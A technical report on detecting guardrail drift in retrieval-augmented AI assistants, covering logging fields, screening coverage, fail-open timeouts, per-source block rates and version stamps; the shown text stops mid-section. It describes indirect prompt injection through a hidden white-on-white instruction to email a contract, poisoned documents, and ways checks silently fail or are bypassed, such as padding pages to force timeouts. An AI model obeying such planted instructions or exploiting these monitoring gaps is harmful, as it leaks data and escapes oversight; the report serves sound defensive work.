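# Operational metrics for detecting guardrail drift in deployed retrieval-augmented AI systems

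## Guardrails in a retrieval-augmented system and how they drift

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever finds document passages relevant to a user's question, and the application adds them to a large language model's input along with the question. The model can then answer using information that was not in its training data, such as a company's own files or web pages published that morning. Many of these applications also let the model call tools, which are software functions that send an email, query a database or open a support ticket.

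When a model answers from retrieved text, it may follow an instruction that someone planted on a web page, or give an employee information from a file they have no right to open. Operators therefore add guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that can block, remove, rewrite or flag what passes through the system. Guardrail drift is a decline in how much these checks stop after a team has tested, approved and launched them. It may appear months later, while the checks are still switched on.

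### One question through the pipeline

A hypothetical company assistant answers 10,000 questions a day. For each question, its retriever selects 20 candidate passages, which are pieces of documents that may go into the model's context. Of the 200,000 passages a day, 140,000 come from internal pages, 40,000 from external email and 20,000 from the public web. Each of these is a source class, a set of documents with the same origin and level of trust. The model also makes 2,000 tool calls a day. One morning, an employee in purchasing asks the assistant to check whether a supplier's pump seals will arrive by Friday and to open a ticket if they will not.

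A retrieval-augmented system indexes documents before a user asks a question. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step, software converts raw PDFs, web pages and tables into clean text, keeps headings, dates and authorship as metadata, and splits the text into slightly overlapping chunks to preserve context. It then builds one index for matching exact words and another for matching meaning. Guardrails at this stage check where a document comes from, scan it for hidden or instruction-like text, and label its origin and sensitivity. They should stop poisoned documents, which an attacker writes so that the retriever will find them later. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, place one of the system's two essential trust boundaries here, because a document that an attacker controls can enter storage and stay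 there. Researchers have paid little attention to defending this boundary. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 works by the point where the attack or defence acts, and found 42 papers on attacks that start at the knowledge base but only 4 on defences there.

An input guardrail first checks the question for attempts to make the model break its rules. The retriever then searches the indexes, and the most important control at this step is permission. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend enforcing access rights before the search wherever possible, so that a document the user may not open cannot influence the results. For the pump seal question, the search returns a typical mix of 14 internal passages, 4 from email and 2 from the web.

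A ranking step puts the most useful passages first, and a filter checks them. NVIDIA publishes a widely known library of such filters, and its *NeMo Guardrails* explains that a check at this point can reject a passage or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. Altering a passage to remove or neutralize its unsafe parts is called sanitization. Suppose one of the two web passages contains an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward the supplier's contract to an outside address. The filter should remove that line or drop the passage.

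The application then assembles the prompt by joining the surviving passages to the operator's instructions and the employee's question. Nouyep and colleagues put their other trust boundary here because any text an attacker has got this far can now influence the output directly. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The usual control is to label each passage as untrusted. This helps, but as Natanzi and Tang point out, the model receives the instructions and documents as natural language in the same context, so a label does not create a hard boundary between them.

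The model writes that the seals will arrive on Monday and cites the supplier's email. An output guardrail checks the answer for confidential data, harmful content and unsupported claims. One useful metric at this stage is citation coverage, the share of an answer's factual claims that carry a citation.

Finally, the model calls the ticket tool with a tool payload, the structured arguments of the call, which here are a title, a supplier number and a level of urgency. A validator checks that the fields are present and of the right type, and a policy check determines whether this employee may open such a ticket. The system may also wait for a person's approval before an irreversible action. If the white-on-white line had passed every earlier check and the model had tried to email the contract, these controls would be the last chance to stop it. Natanzi and Tang prefer deterministic controls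 like these wherever a rule can be enforced outside the model, because they don't depend on the model reasoning correctly under attack. Classifiers that evaluate meaning are probabilistic and will always miss something.

Not every system has all of these checks. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists guardrails at the input, retrieval, dialogue, tool-call and output stages, and notes that input and output guardrails are the most common. An operator who uses only those two does not check the retrieved passages or the tool-call payloads.

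### What counts as drift

Guardrail drift is a decline over time in how well a guardrail enforces the policy for which the operator approved it. Detecting drift requires an earlier measurement for comparison, with the approved policy as the standard. If the company decides that staff may now see supplier prices, and the output guardrail stops removing them, the change is not drift because it follows the policy.

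*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "drift" differently, applying "safety drift" to an agent that refuses a malicious request in writing and then starts carrying it out a few steps later. That failure occurs within a single task, whereas detecting guardrail drift means comparing the same control at two dates.

Guardrail drift has three causes. One is that the threats may change while the guardrail stays the same. Many filters look for planted text that stands out from its surroundings, but Xu and colleagues observe that newer attacks use fluent passages that fit the collection.

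Ordinary traffic can change too, with no attacker involved. Staff start pasting whole reports into their questions, or the company connects a new mailbox, and the guardrail receives inputs unlike those in its approval test. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had five language models act as guardrails and judge 6,795 harmful queries twice, once alone and once with five relevant Wikipedia passages attached. The passages did not make the queries any less harmful, but the verdict flipped in 10.9 per cent of cases on average, and in 24 per cent for the worst of the five, Llama Guard 4. On average, 72 per cent of the flips went from right to wrong, meaning that a guardrail passed a harmful query it had caught when the query was alone. When the same models judged answers, 8.4 per cent of verdicts flipped. A single attached passage accounted for most of the effect,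 and further ones added little. The experiment shows that a change in what accompanies a question can weaken an unchanged guardrail, but it does not show drift in a live system, because it compares two kinds of input at one moment.

The remaining cause is a change that the operator or a supplier makes to a component. OpenAI, for example, offers a moderation service that scores a model's input and output for harmful content. In one edition of its guide to the service, OpenAI said that it planned to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies built on the scores might need recalibration. Suppose the invented assistant uses such a service and blocks every email passage that scores above 0.8. After an upgrade, a threatening email that used to score 0.85 scores 0.75 and passes, even though the operator's code has not changed and the new model may well be better than the old one.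 A changed prompt, parser or software framework can do similar harm.

Drift also differs from a gap that was there from the start. If the invented assistant's filter has never read email attachments, it has caught nothing in them since launch day. Comparison with a launch-day baseline will never reveal such a gap, because the baseline contains it. It is often hard to tell whether a real failure is drift or an original gap. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced 18 cases in which safety evidence went missing inside a software framework, and reserved the word "drift" for a control shown to work, then fail, then work again. None of the 18 met that standard, mostly because a repair shows that the version just before it was broken but provides little evidence about earlier versions.

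A case at Microsoft has the same difficulty. Customers can set a policy to keep Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft 365, away from emails with certain confidentiality labels. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the policy failed for messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, while other folders appeared unaffected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and a fix began to roll out in early February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue", which could equally describe a control that stopped covering the two folders or one that never covered them. A dated test from, say, the previous autumn, in which Copilot correctly ignored a labelled draft, would show that the control had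 once worked.

### Catch rate and false-positive rate

The easiest thing to measure is whether a system's behaviour has changed at all. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, defines a drift statistic for two consecutive versions of a system. In practice a team estimates it by sending one fixed test set through both:

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{changed}}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests in the test set, and $n_{\text{changed}}$ is the number that the new version handles differently from the old one, for instance by abstaining where the old one answered. $D$ is the share of requests whose outcome changed. Computing $D$ requires no labels, but without them it doesn't show whether a change is a repair or a regression, so *RADE* treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the changed requests.

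To say that a guardrail has become worse, someone has to know which items were harmful. Suppose the operator of the invented assistant labels 1,000 passages by hand, 100 of them harmful. Many of the 900 harmless ones are difficult on purpose, such as security training pages that quote real attacks. At launch the filter gives these results:

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
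| Harmful passages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless passages | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The catch rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the control stops, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly stops or alters, here 18 of 900, or 2 per cent. Each rate's denominator is the total of its own row, so neither rate depends on how many harmful items are in the set.

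An operator needs both rates because a filter can get worse while the number of passages it blocks stays the same. Suppose that six months later the same filter blocks 63 of the harmful passages and 45 of the harmless ones. The total is still 108, as at launch, but the catch rate has dropped to 63 per cent and the false-positive rate has risen to 5 per cent.

The problem is worse in live traffic because harmful passages are rare. Suppose 20 of the hypothetical assistant's 200,000 daily passages are harmful, and the filter catches 18 of them while wrongly blocking 0.5 per cent of the rest. It then blocks about 1,018 passages a day, roughly 1,000 of them harmless. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the daily count drops by six, which is less than a count of that size varies by chance.

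### Why a weakened control raises no error

When a guardrail filter passes a harmful passage, it returns a valid "pass" verdict in the same format and the same few milliseconds as when it passes a harmless one. This raises no error, so the software doesn't catch the failure or retry the check.

Standard monitoring does not help much, because it only checks that a reply arrived. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about error rates, response times and availability checks, and classes 53 per cent of the verifiable public incidents it studied as silent. That figure excludes failures nobody has noticed yet, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems in general. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes how an intermediate server can drop an important user message and the model answers without it. Because the reply is properly formatted, the web layer records complete success. Guardrails can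 fail in the same way. In one case Liao reproduced, the detector found the forbidden text, but the surrounding framework never passed the result to the blocking step.

Adding more automated checks only partly solves the problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on eight weeks of complete incident reviews from one production system. The system's defences, which included thousands of tests and hundreds of declarative checks, prevented none of the new kinds of silent failure but kept 87 per cent of them from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the output. This is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because people write tests for failures they have already imagined.

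### What NIST found about monitoring

Operators will not easily find an accepted method for measuring all this. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which examines how organizations monitor AI systems after launch. The report draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, industry and research, and on a review of 87 papers.

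They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

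Guardrail drift spans functionality, security and operations. A falling catch rate concerns both functionality and security, and the logs needed to detect it belong to operations.

Participants described a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring. One said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and the reviewed papers contain the same complaint about metrics. Several of the difficulties apply directly to guardrails. Participants asked how to establish a baseline, and saw a need for thresholds that would trigger a review when performance departs from it. They lacked the good labelled data needed to compute a catch rate. They were also unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. The study is qualitative. It collects what practitioners and papers report, and does not test any monitoring method or measure how often systems fail. Its literature search ended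 in June 2025.

Later research has not obviously filled this gap. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents, published up to March 2026, in *Beyond Component Testing*. They found only 14 that deal mainly with whether a system remains valid over time, the fewest for any of their five topics. The count does not measure the quality of those 14 papers.

Participants in the NIST workshops also cited the difficulty of logging across distributed infrastructure as an obstacle. The invented assistant's document parser, passage filter and tool validator may be separate services from separate vendors, each with its own log. Unless those logs share an identifier for the request, nobody can trace the pump-seal question from the supplier's email to the ticket.

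## What to record at each control

A shared request identifier helps only if every control writes a record for every item it should have checked, including the items it passed. An item is whatever the control judges one at a time: a candidate passage at the passage filter, a payload at the tool validator, an answer at the output guardrail. For the pump-seal question, the invented assistant's passage filter writes 20 records. The one for the web passage with the white-on-white instruction might look like this:

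| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | q-58213 |
| Item identifier | web-7731, passage 4 |
| Control | passage filter |
| Source class | public web |
| Arrived | yes, 09:14:02 |
| Examined | yes |
| Flagged | yes, score 0.93 |
| Acted on | yes, one line removed |
| Reason code | hidden instruction |
| Response time | 41 ms |
| Release | r-118 |

The reason code should come from a short fixed list, so that software can count it. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, part of a logging library, gives a usable pattern. Every finding has a risk category and a severity, and may also have a score and the identifier and version of the policy behind it. Operators should make the policy version compulsory, since "confidential data" may cover more in one version than in the next. The list of reason codes should also include cases where the control gives no verdict, such as a timeout,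 a service error or an unreadable file.

Recording the score lets the operator calculate later how many passages a different threshold would have blocked, without rerunning the filter. Rising response times give early warning of timeouts. A sudden drop is also worth investigating, because a filter that used to take 41 milliseconds and now takes 2 may be receiving empty text.

### Four counts and screening coverage

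An item has arrived when it reaches the point where policy requires a check. The control has examined the item once the control returns a valid verdict, and has flagged the item if that verdict is a violation. The application acts on the item by blocking, removing or rewriting something.

Operators need all four counts because the gaps between them have different causes. Items that arrive but are not examined point to timeouts, unreadable formats or a route around the control. When the control flags items but the application does not act on them, the gap may be intentional. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) advises teams to run a new guardrail in observe-only mode first, logging its flags on safe, doubtful and risky conversations to find false alarms before it blocks anything. But the same gap appears when a team forgets to switch blocking on, or when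 a positive detection never reaches the block decision. A count of detections alone would look normal in all of these cases.

Screening coverage is the share of items that should have been checked and were:

$$\text{screening coverage} = \frac{n_{\text{examined}}}{n_{\text{arrived}}}$$

The component before the control has to count the passages that should reach the control. If the filter counts them itself, a passage that takes another route is missing from both this count and the count of passages checked, so coverage stays at 100 per cent. Such routes are easy to leave open. AI in Testing Daily gives the example of a background task that still has permission to call the model directly and so skips the safety gateway.

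A saved configuration does not prove that a control examines anything. Klymok (2025), a user of Microsoft's Azure cloud, set up a content filter and tried to trigger every category in it through both the test console and the API. The filter never triggered, and the expected log entries never appeared. If arrivals were counted independently, the records would show many arrivals and no examinations, which would distinguish this failure from a quiet week.

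### Checks that fail open

When a control cannot return a verdict, the application must either hold the item back or let it through. Engineers call the first choice failing closed and the second failing open. Suppose the invented assistant's passage filter has a time limit and fails open, and one day it times out on 4 per cent of passages, spread evenly:

| | Normal day | Day with timeouts |
|---|---:|---:|
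| Passages arrived | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Passages examined | 200,000 | 192,000 |
| Passages blocked | 1,018 | 977 |
| Block rate | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| Screening coverage | 100% | 96% |

The block rate doesn't change, because blocks and examinations both fall by 4 per cent. The daily block count drops by 41, but nobody would notice that either, because a count near 1,000 varies by about 32 through chance alone. Each day, 8,000 passages reach the model without being examined.

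Timeouts rarely spread evenly across sources, because long web pages take longer to scan and an attacker can pad a page to cause a timeout. If all 8,000 timeouts fell on the assistant's 20,000 daily web passages, coverage of web passages would be 60 per cent, while overall coverage would still be 96 per cent. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the harmful web passages it reads would then stop about 54 per cent of those that arrive, assuming harmful passages time out as often as harmless ones. Operators should therefore calculate coverage separately for each source class.

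AI in Testing Daily recommends that when an outside guardrail times out, an application stop safely, log the failure, and never send unscreened replies. That is right for a tool call that sends money or email. When the check times out on a retrieved passage, it may be enough to drop that passage and answer from the other 19, though the answer will be somewhat less complete.

The choice can depend on one line of configuration. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many model providers. Its *Google Cloud Model Armor* documents a setting, on by default, that fails a request whenever Google's screening service returns an error. LiteLLM also describes a separate option, off by default, that lets certain attachments through when the service cannot scan them. Operators can change either setting when users complain about failed requests, so both belong in the version stamps described below.

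Logging software also needs to interpret vendors' responses correctly. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a January 2024 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer shows a response with the ordinary finish reason "stop" and, in another field, the error message "The contents are not filtered". The answer was empty, so no unscreened text got out, but software that checked only the finish reason would have logged the answer as examined and passed. According to Microsoft, a call returns an error when the company's content filter rejects the prompt. Software that treats every such error as an outage would record a successful block as a missing verdict.

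### Version stamps

A fall in any of these numbers is hard to explain unless the record identifies the components that were running. Each record needs a version for:

- the parser, which determines what text the system extracts from a file
- the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that the search can compare meanings
- the index, with the date of its last build
- the ranker
- the prompt template
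- the guardrail model, its threshold and its behaviour on failure
- the tool schema, which defines the fields a payload may contain
- the main model

The index should store each passage with the parser and embedding versions used to process it. After a parser upgrade, a team may take weeks to reprocess its old documents. During that time, one query can retrieve passages from both parser versions, so recording the current version for every passage would mislabel some of them.

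Hosted models need similar care, because an application often requests a model by a general name and the supplier chooses which version responds. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has separate fields for the requested and responding models in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. In its examples, these are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". The second name is the one to record. If a supplier upgrades a model without changing its name, as OpenAI said it planned to do with its moderation service, the stamp will not show the change, and only repeated tests on known cases will reveal it.

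The 200,000 records written each day don't each need to contain eight versions. In the sample record, "r-118" points to a stored list of the request-time components, and each passage has its own indexing stamps. The list is reliable only if software generates it from the running components, because a list typed by hand into a release document describes what the team meant to deploy, which may differ from what is running.

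### Assigning source classes

The connector, the software that imports documents from a mailbox, drive or website, should assign each document a source class at indexing, based on how the document came in. An attacker who writes a web page can also write its title and author field, but has less control over which connector fetches it. Every passage inherits the class of its document.

Copying a document can hide its original source class. When an employee saves a supplier's attachment to a shared drive, the drive's connector treats the copy as an ordinary internal file. The operator can preserve the original class as metadata where the systems allow it. A document with mixed origins should have the class of its least trusted part, so the model's summary of web pages stays in the public-web class.

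Suppose a faulty connector labels 8,000 of the assistant's 40,000 daily email passages as internal. If internal pages get a lighter check, those passages are not checked against the email rules. Screening coverage for email stays at 100 per cent, because the mislabelled passages drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. But email's share of all passages falls from 20 to 16 per cent, and the share from internal pages rises from 70 to 74 per cent. The error also distorts the block rates of both classes.

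A sudden change in the mix is therefore worth an alert, but a connector that was wrong from the start produces no change. To find such an error, someone has to trace a random sample of passages back to their origin. In this example about 5.4 per cent of the "internal" passages are really email, and a sample of 50 would contain at least one of them about 94 per cent of the time.

An empty class can do more damage than a wrong one if the software defaults to "internal". It is safer to record "unknown", apply the strictest checks and report the unknown passages as a separate class. Reports that leave out blank labels hide the items that went wrong. *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a similar problem. If a request fails before the service has determined which model it is for, the resulting metrics have no model label, so anyone who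 filters by model can undercount errors. The documentation's remedy is to query the total without a label. The invented operator can do the same by checking each day that its three classes and the unknown passages add up to 200,000.

### What standards and cloud services provide

OpenTelemetry's conventions organize a request into spans, each a timed record of one operation. They define spans for retrieval, model calls and tool execution, but their list of standard operations has no guardrail check. The retrieval span has a field for the data source, which an operator can map to a source class, but no field for how far to trust that source. It includes document identifiers and relevance scores only if someone turns them on.

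Part of this gap is intentional. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) points out that a standard verdict would require a standard policy, and policies differ between organizations. The conventions also leave out whether the user had a right to the data and how sensitive it was. Kovrr has a commercial interest in the gap because it sells software for joining such information to the logs, but the published fields match its description.

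The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. When a field is renamed, a query for the old name may return zero without an error, so a chart of flagged passages would wrongly suggest that there were no attacks. Kovrr recommends translating incoming data into an internal format, so that a renamed field requires one change to the mapping.

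Some suppliers have added their own guardrail records. Microsoft offers a guardrail span nested under the operation it protects, and one operation can have several when checks run in sequence. NVIDIA defines its own guardrail fields alongside the OpenTelemetry ones. Both work only if the operator has turned on tracing, which for NVIDIA means enabling a setting and configuring a destination for the data.

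The large cloud providers offer ready-made guardrail counts, mostly for items their services examined. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists invocations, interventions, errors, response times and throttled requests, which the service turned away to limit load. Throttled requests count as neither invocations nor errors. If throttling had caused the 8,000 missing verdicts in the example above, and the application had not retried, AWS would report 192,000 invocations, no errors and a normal intervention rate. The operator has to add the throttled requests to the invocations to get the true denominator.

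Google Cloud reports flagged and blocked interactions separately for Model Armor, its screening service, and reports blocks only where the customer has chosen a blocking mode. Its total counts the prompts and responses analysed, so it excludes any that never reached the service. Microsoft Azure reports the number of blocked requests and the block rate.

AWS lets customers split the figures by guardrail version, by policy type and by input or output. Google lets them filter by template and by whether the text was a prompt or a response. Neither service breaks the figures down by source class. An application that joins 20 passages into one prompt and has the service check it once gets one verdict for all 20 and can't tell which passage caused it. The operator has to submit passages separately and log the source class, arrival count, final action and version stamps itself.

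OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that fitting each new framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing teams of AI agents that inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code. Automated checks run on the output, and engineers review the result.

### Detailed logs and privacy

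Someone usually has to read a blocked passage to decide whether the block was correct. But these passages often contain salaries, passwords or customer data, and a log that stores their text creates a second copy, often accessible to people who could not open the original. Google Cloud warns that if customers enable logging for Model Armor, the logs can contain prompts and responses, or tool calls and their results, along with the verdicts.

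By default, OpenTelemetry records no instructions, inputs or outputs. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the log. This suits guardrail records because most of the fields in the sample record contain no document text, and the operator can delete a passage from the store without changing the counts. Operators can also redact sensitive content in the collector, the program that receives and forwards monitoring data. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) includes redaction among the collector's tasks. However, removing the account number from a passage may also remove the reason for the block.

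Sampling reduces the exposure, but the operator has to choose carefully what to sample. Many tracing systems decide whether to keep a trace at the start of the request, when the operation and the requested model are available but the guardrail's verdict is not. A 1 per cent sample therefore discards about 99 per cent of the blocks as well, so the four counts should come from all traffic, before any sampling. The records without text can also cover all traffic, because the assistant's 200,000 daily passage records take up about 200 megabytes at roughly one kilobyte each.

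Only the text needs sampling. The hypothetical operator keeps the text of every blocked passage, every passage without a verdict, and 1,000 randomly chosen passed ones each day. The random sample is good for estimating common errors, such as a parser that garbles tables, but nearly useless for finding missed attacks. If 2 harmful passages a day get through among roughly 199,000 passed ones, the sample would include one about every 100 days. Even if the catch rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the sample would include one only about every 25 days.

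Retention involves a similar compromise. The operator might keep text for 30 days, records without text for 13 months to allow comparison with the same month a year earlier, and daily counts for longer. If drift is discovered six months after it began, the text from its first weeks will be gone. The operator can also keep a small set of hand-labelled passages, stripped of personal data, for as long as the control is in use. This preserves some evidence of how the control behaved at launch without permanently archiving everyone's email.

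## Counting blocked retrievals by source class

With records like these, an operator can calculate the block rate, which is the number of passages a filter blocked divided by the number it examined, without labelling any by hand. As the example of 1,000 labelled passages showed, a filter can get worse without blocking fewer passages. The block rate can also change because the search system changed, even if the filter works as well as before.

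### One rate and three unknowns

Let $p$ be the share of examined passages that are harmful, $r$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The filter blocks a share $r$ of the harmful passages and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, so the block rate $b$ is

$$b = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

The log records $b$ but none of the quantities on the right side of the equation. One equation can't determine three unknowns, so very different situations can produce the same block rate.

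Take the invented assistant's 40,000 email passages a day, and suppose that a phishing campaign has made 200 of them harmful, or 0.5 per cent. This is far more than in the quiet period assumed earlier. The table compares the filter at launch with two ways it could be failing later:

| Invented email class, per day | At launch | Weaker filter | Weaker filter, twice the attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
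| Harmful passages | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Harmful passages blocked | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| Harmless passages blocked | 398 | 478 | 396 |
| Total blocked | 578 | 578 | 576 |
| Harmful passages missed | 20 | 100 | 220 |

In the middle column, the catch rate drops by 40 percentage points, but a 0.2-point rise in the false-positive rate completely hides the drop. Such a small rise is enough because harmless passages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. A new version of a classifier could easily cause both changes at once, for instance by reacting more to security vocabulary and less to fluent planted instructions. In the last column, the filter misses eleven times as many harmful passages as at launch, but the daily count differs by only two.

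A change in the harmful share can also change the block rate of a control that has stayed the same. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that extracts claims from 20 retrieved passages and uses a language model to find which claims contradict each other. The gate discards everything retrieved for a question if there are too many contradictions or too few independent sources. For the test, GPT-4o-mini inserted factual errors into clean passages. Averaged over four sets of questions, the gate blocked 12.8 per cent of clean retrievals, 51.4 per cent of those in which half the passages had errors, and all of those in which every passage did.

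All blocks on the clean retrievals are false positives, but an operator watching live traffic would see only the total. A block rate of 51.4 per cent could mean that every question retrieves a half-polluted set or, by the equation, that about 44 per cent of questions retrieve a fully polluted set and the rest a clean one. The experiment used simulated pollution, so these rates shouldn't be expected in a live system.

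Reading a sample of the blocked passages helps estimate the false-positive rate but doesn't establish the catch rate. Suppose reviewers find that 180 of the 578 blocks in the invented email class were correct and 398 were mistakes. Because nearly all email is harmless, 398 mistakes put the false-positive rate close to 1 per cent whatever the value of $p$. The 180 correct blocks fix only the product of $p$ and $r$, since they could come from 200 harmful passages and a 90 per cent catch rate or from 360 harmful passages and a 50 per cent catch rate. To tell these cases apart, reviewers also need data on the harmful passages that got through, which they can collect by finding such passages in the traffic or by inserting known ones.

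### Counting each class separately

Adding the source classes together creates another problem. Suppose that the invented assistant's filter has a different block rate for each class, and that the company then installs a new ranker, which fills 10,000 places a day with internal pages instead of web pages:

| Source class | Block rate | Passages before | Blocks before | Passages after | Blocks after |
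|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal | 0.1% | 140,000 | 140 | 150,000 | 150 |
| Email | 1.445% | 40,000 | 578 | 40,000 | 578 |
| Web | 3% | 20,000 | 600 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Total | | 200,000 | 1,318 | 200,000 | 1,028 |

The total number of blocked retrievals falls by 22 per cent because the assistant reads fewer web pages. Every source class has the same block rate as before, so the filter is not at fault. A team that watched only the total would see a drop much too large to be chance and start looking for a fault in the filter.

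The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the new ranker had instead replaced 10,000 internal pages with web pages, and the filter's block rate on web pages had dropped from 3 to about 2 per cent in the same release. The filter would block 130 internal passages, 578 from email and 610 from the web. The total would still be 1,318, even though the filter would be checking more web pages and blocking a share of them about a third smaller than before.

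An operator can separate the two effects by calculating how many blocks to expect today if the filter still behaved as it did at baseline:

$$E = \sum_s N_s\, b_s^{0}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of passages from class $s$ that the filter examined today, and $b_s^{0}$ is that class's block rate in the baseline period. With the first ranker, the expected and actual numbers of blocks are both 1,028, so there is no reason to suspect the filter. With the second, the actual number is 290 below the expected 1,608, which suggests that the filter is blocking web pages less often than it did in the baseline period.

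The accuracy of this calculation depends on how the classes are defined. If a ranker starts placing forum posts above manufacturers' pages, the harmful share of web passages rises even though their number stays the same. Splitting the web class into smaller ones would reveal this, but each would have fewer blocks and therefore a noisier block rate. A class's block rate can also stay constant while its catch rate falls, as the email example showed.

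### Filters before and after the ranking

A filter's position also determines what its block count means. An access filter that runs before the search removes forbidden documents from the searchable set, so they never become candidate passages or count as blocks. If the same filter runs after the search, it blocks each forbidden document the search returns. Moving the filter ahead of the search therefore reduces its block count to zero, even though the control has improved.

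Some systems filter documents before retrieval and others after ranking. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes an industrial deployment that filters by attributes such as product category before retrieval and does not change the scoring. The filter is meant to improve speed and precision, not security, but it still changes which passages later guardrails receive. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system entered in the TREC 2025 search evaluation that re-ranks 1,000 documents, takes the top 100, and keeps the three best that are relevant and come from a web domain with a trust score of at least 0.7. Domains missing from its list score zero, which is a cautious default. But if a new ranker filled the top 100 with unlisted domains, the filter would reject nearly all of them, and the block rate would rise sharply without an attack. Trustworthy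 documents ranked below the top 100 would not be considered as replacements.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as insufficient on its own for enforcing access rights. It is the easiest kind of filtering to build, but the store has already returned the forbidden passage, and only one filter keeps that passage from reaching the model. Filtering on metadata inside the store is stronger but can be hard to maintain, because a policy change may require relabeling every stored passage. The book's worked example uses both methods and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate part of the store.

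Late filters can also leave the model short of material. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which studies how to limit exposure to poisoned documents, gives the exact condition. Suppose a system needs $k$ passages and fetches $\alpha k$ to allow for removals. If a share $h$ of the fetched passages is hidden from the user, $\alpha k(1-h)$ remain, so the system runs short when

$$h > 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

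If the invented assistant fetched 40 passages to fill 20 places, it would run short whenever the filter removed more than half of them. An average across all questions can hide this, because most questions may lose 5 per cent of their passages while questions about pay lose 60 per cent, leaving the model with 16. An attacker can cause the same shortage by planting passages that push clean evidence out of the candidate list, even if the filter catches every planted passage. The system also has to filter any replacements it fetches.

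Filtering inside the index avoids the shortage, but after an operator hides a document, searches can keep returning it until the store makes the update visible to them. A check against the authoritative list after the search takes effect sooner, which is another reason to use both. The number of passages this check blocks is also useful, because the index filter should have removed each of them.

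### Lost access and trust labels

Both kinds of filter depend on labels. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) notes that a metadata filter works only if the access information is still available during retrieval. Rebuilding the index can lose that information, and *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, warns that employees with broad access may change tags by accident.

A rule that excludes passages marked "restricted" lets a passage through when the mark is missing, so the number of blocks falls. A rule that includes only passages marked as open to the user drops an unmarked passage instead, so the number of candidates falls. Either failure need not produce an error. The second is safer, and users are more likely to report it because their answers become incomplete.

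How much partial damage matters depends on the control. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection research, cites a test in which access rules inside the database engine cut leakage between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. A control with a true leak rate of 0.2 per cent would still show no leaks in 1,000 queries about one time in seven, so the better reason to trust such access rules is that they apply a fixed check to every row. Controls that infer permission from meaning are less dependable. The survey reports that the recall of one company's confidentiality filter dropped to 74.35 per cent when users left project names out of their questions, so such a filter could weaken because staff started typing shorter questions. The survey also cites a defence combining different kinds of search that remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of its document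 labels were randomly wrong.

Trust labels can influence the ranking as well as the filter. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes multiplying each passage's similarity to the question by the reliability of its source. Suppose the invented assistant gives internal pages a reliability of 1 and web pages 0.5. A web passage with a similarity of 0.9 then scores 0.45 and ranks below an internal passage with a similarity of 0.6. If a release loses the reliability values and the software treats missing ones as 1, the web passage ranks higher. The share of web passages then rises, and the filter that examines them has more to block.

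Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, put source trust to a large test. Their defence has three layers: a screen for suspicious documents, a trust score for the passages that survive, and a vote among three language models. The trust score is

$$\text{trust} = 0.45\,s + 0.35\,c + 0.20\,v$$

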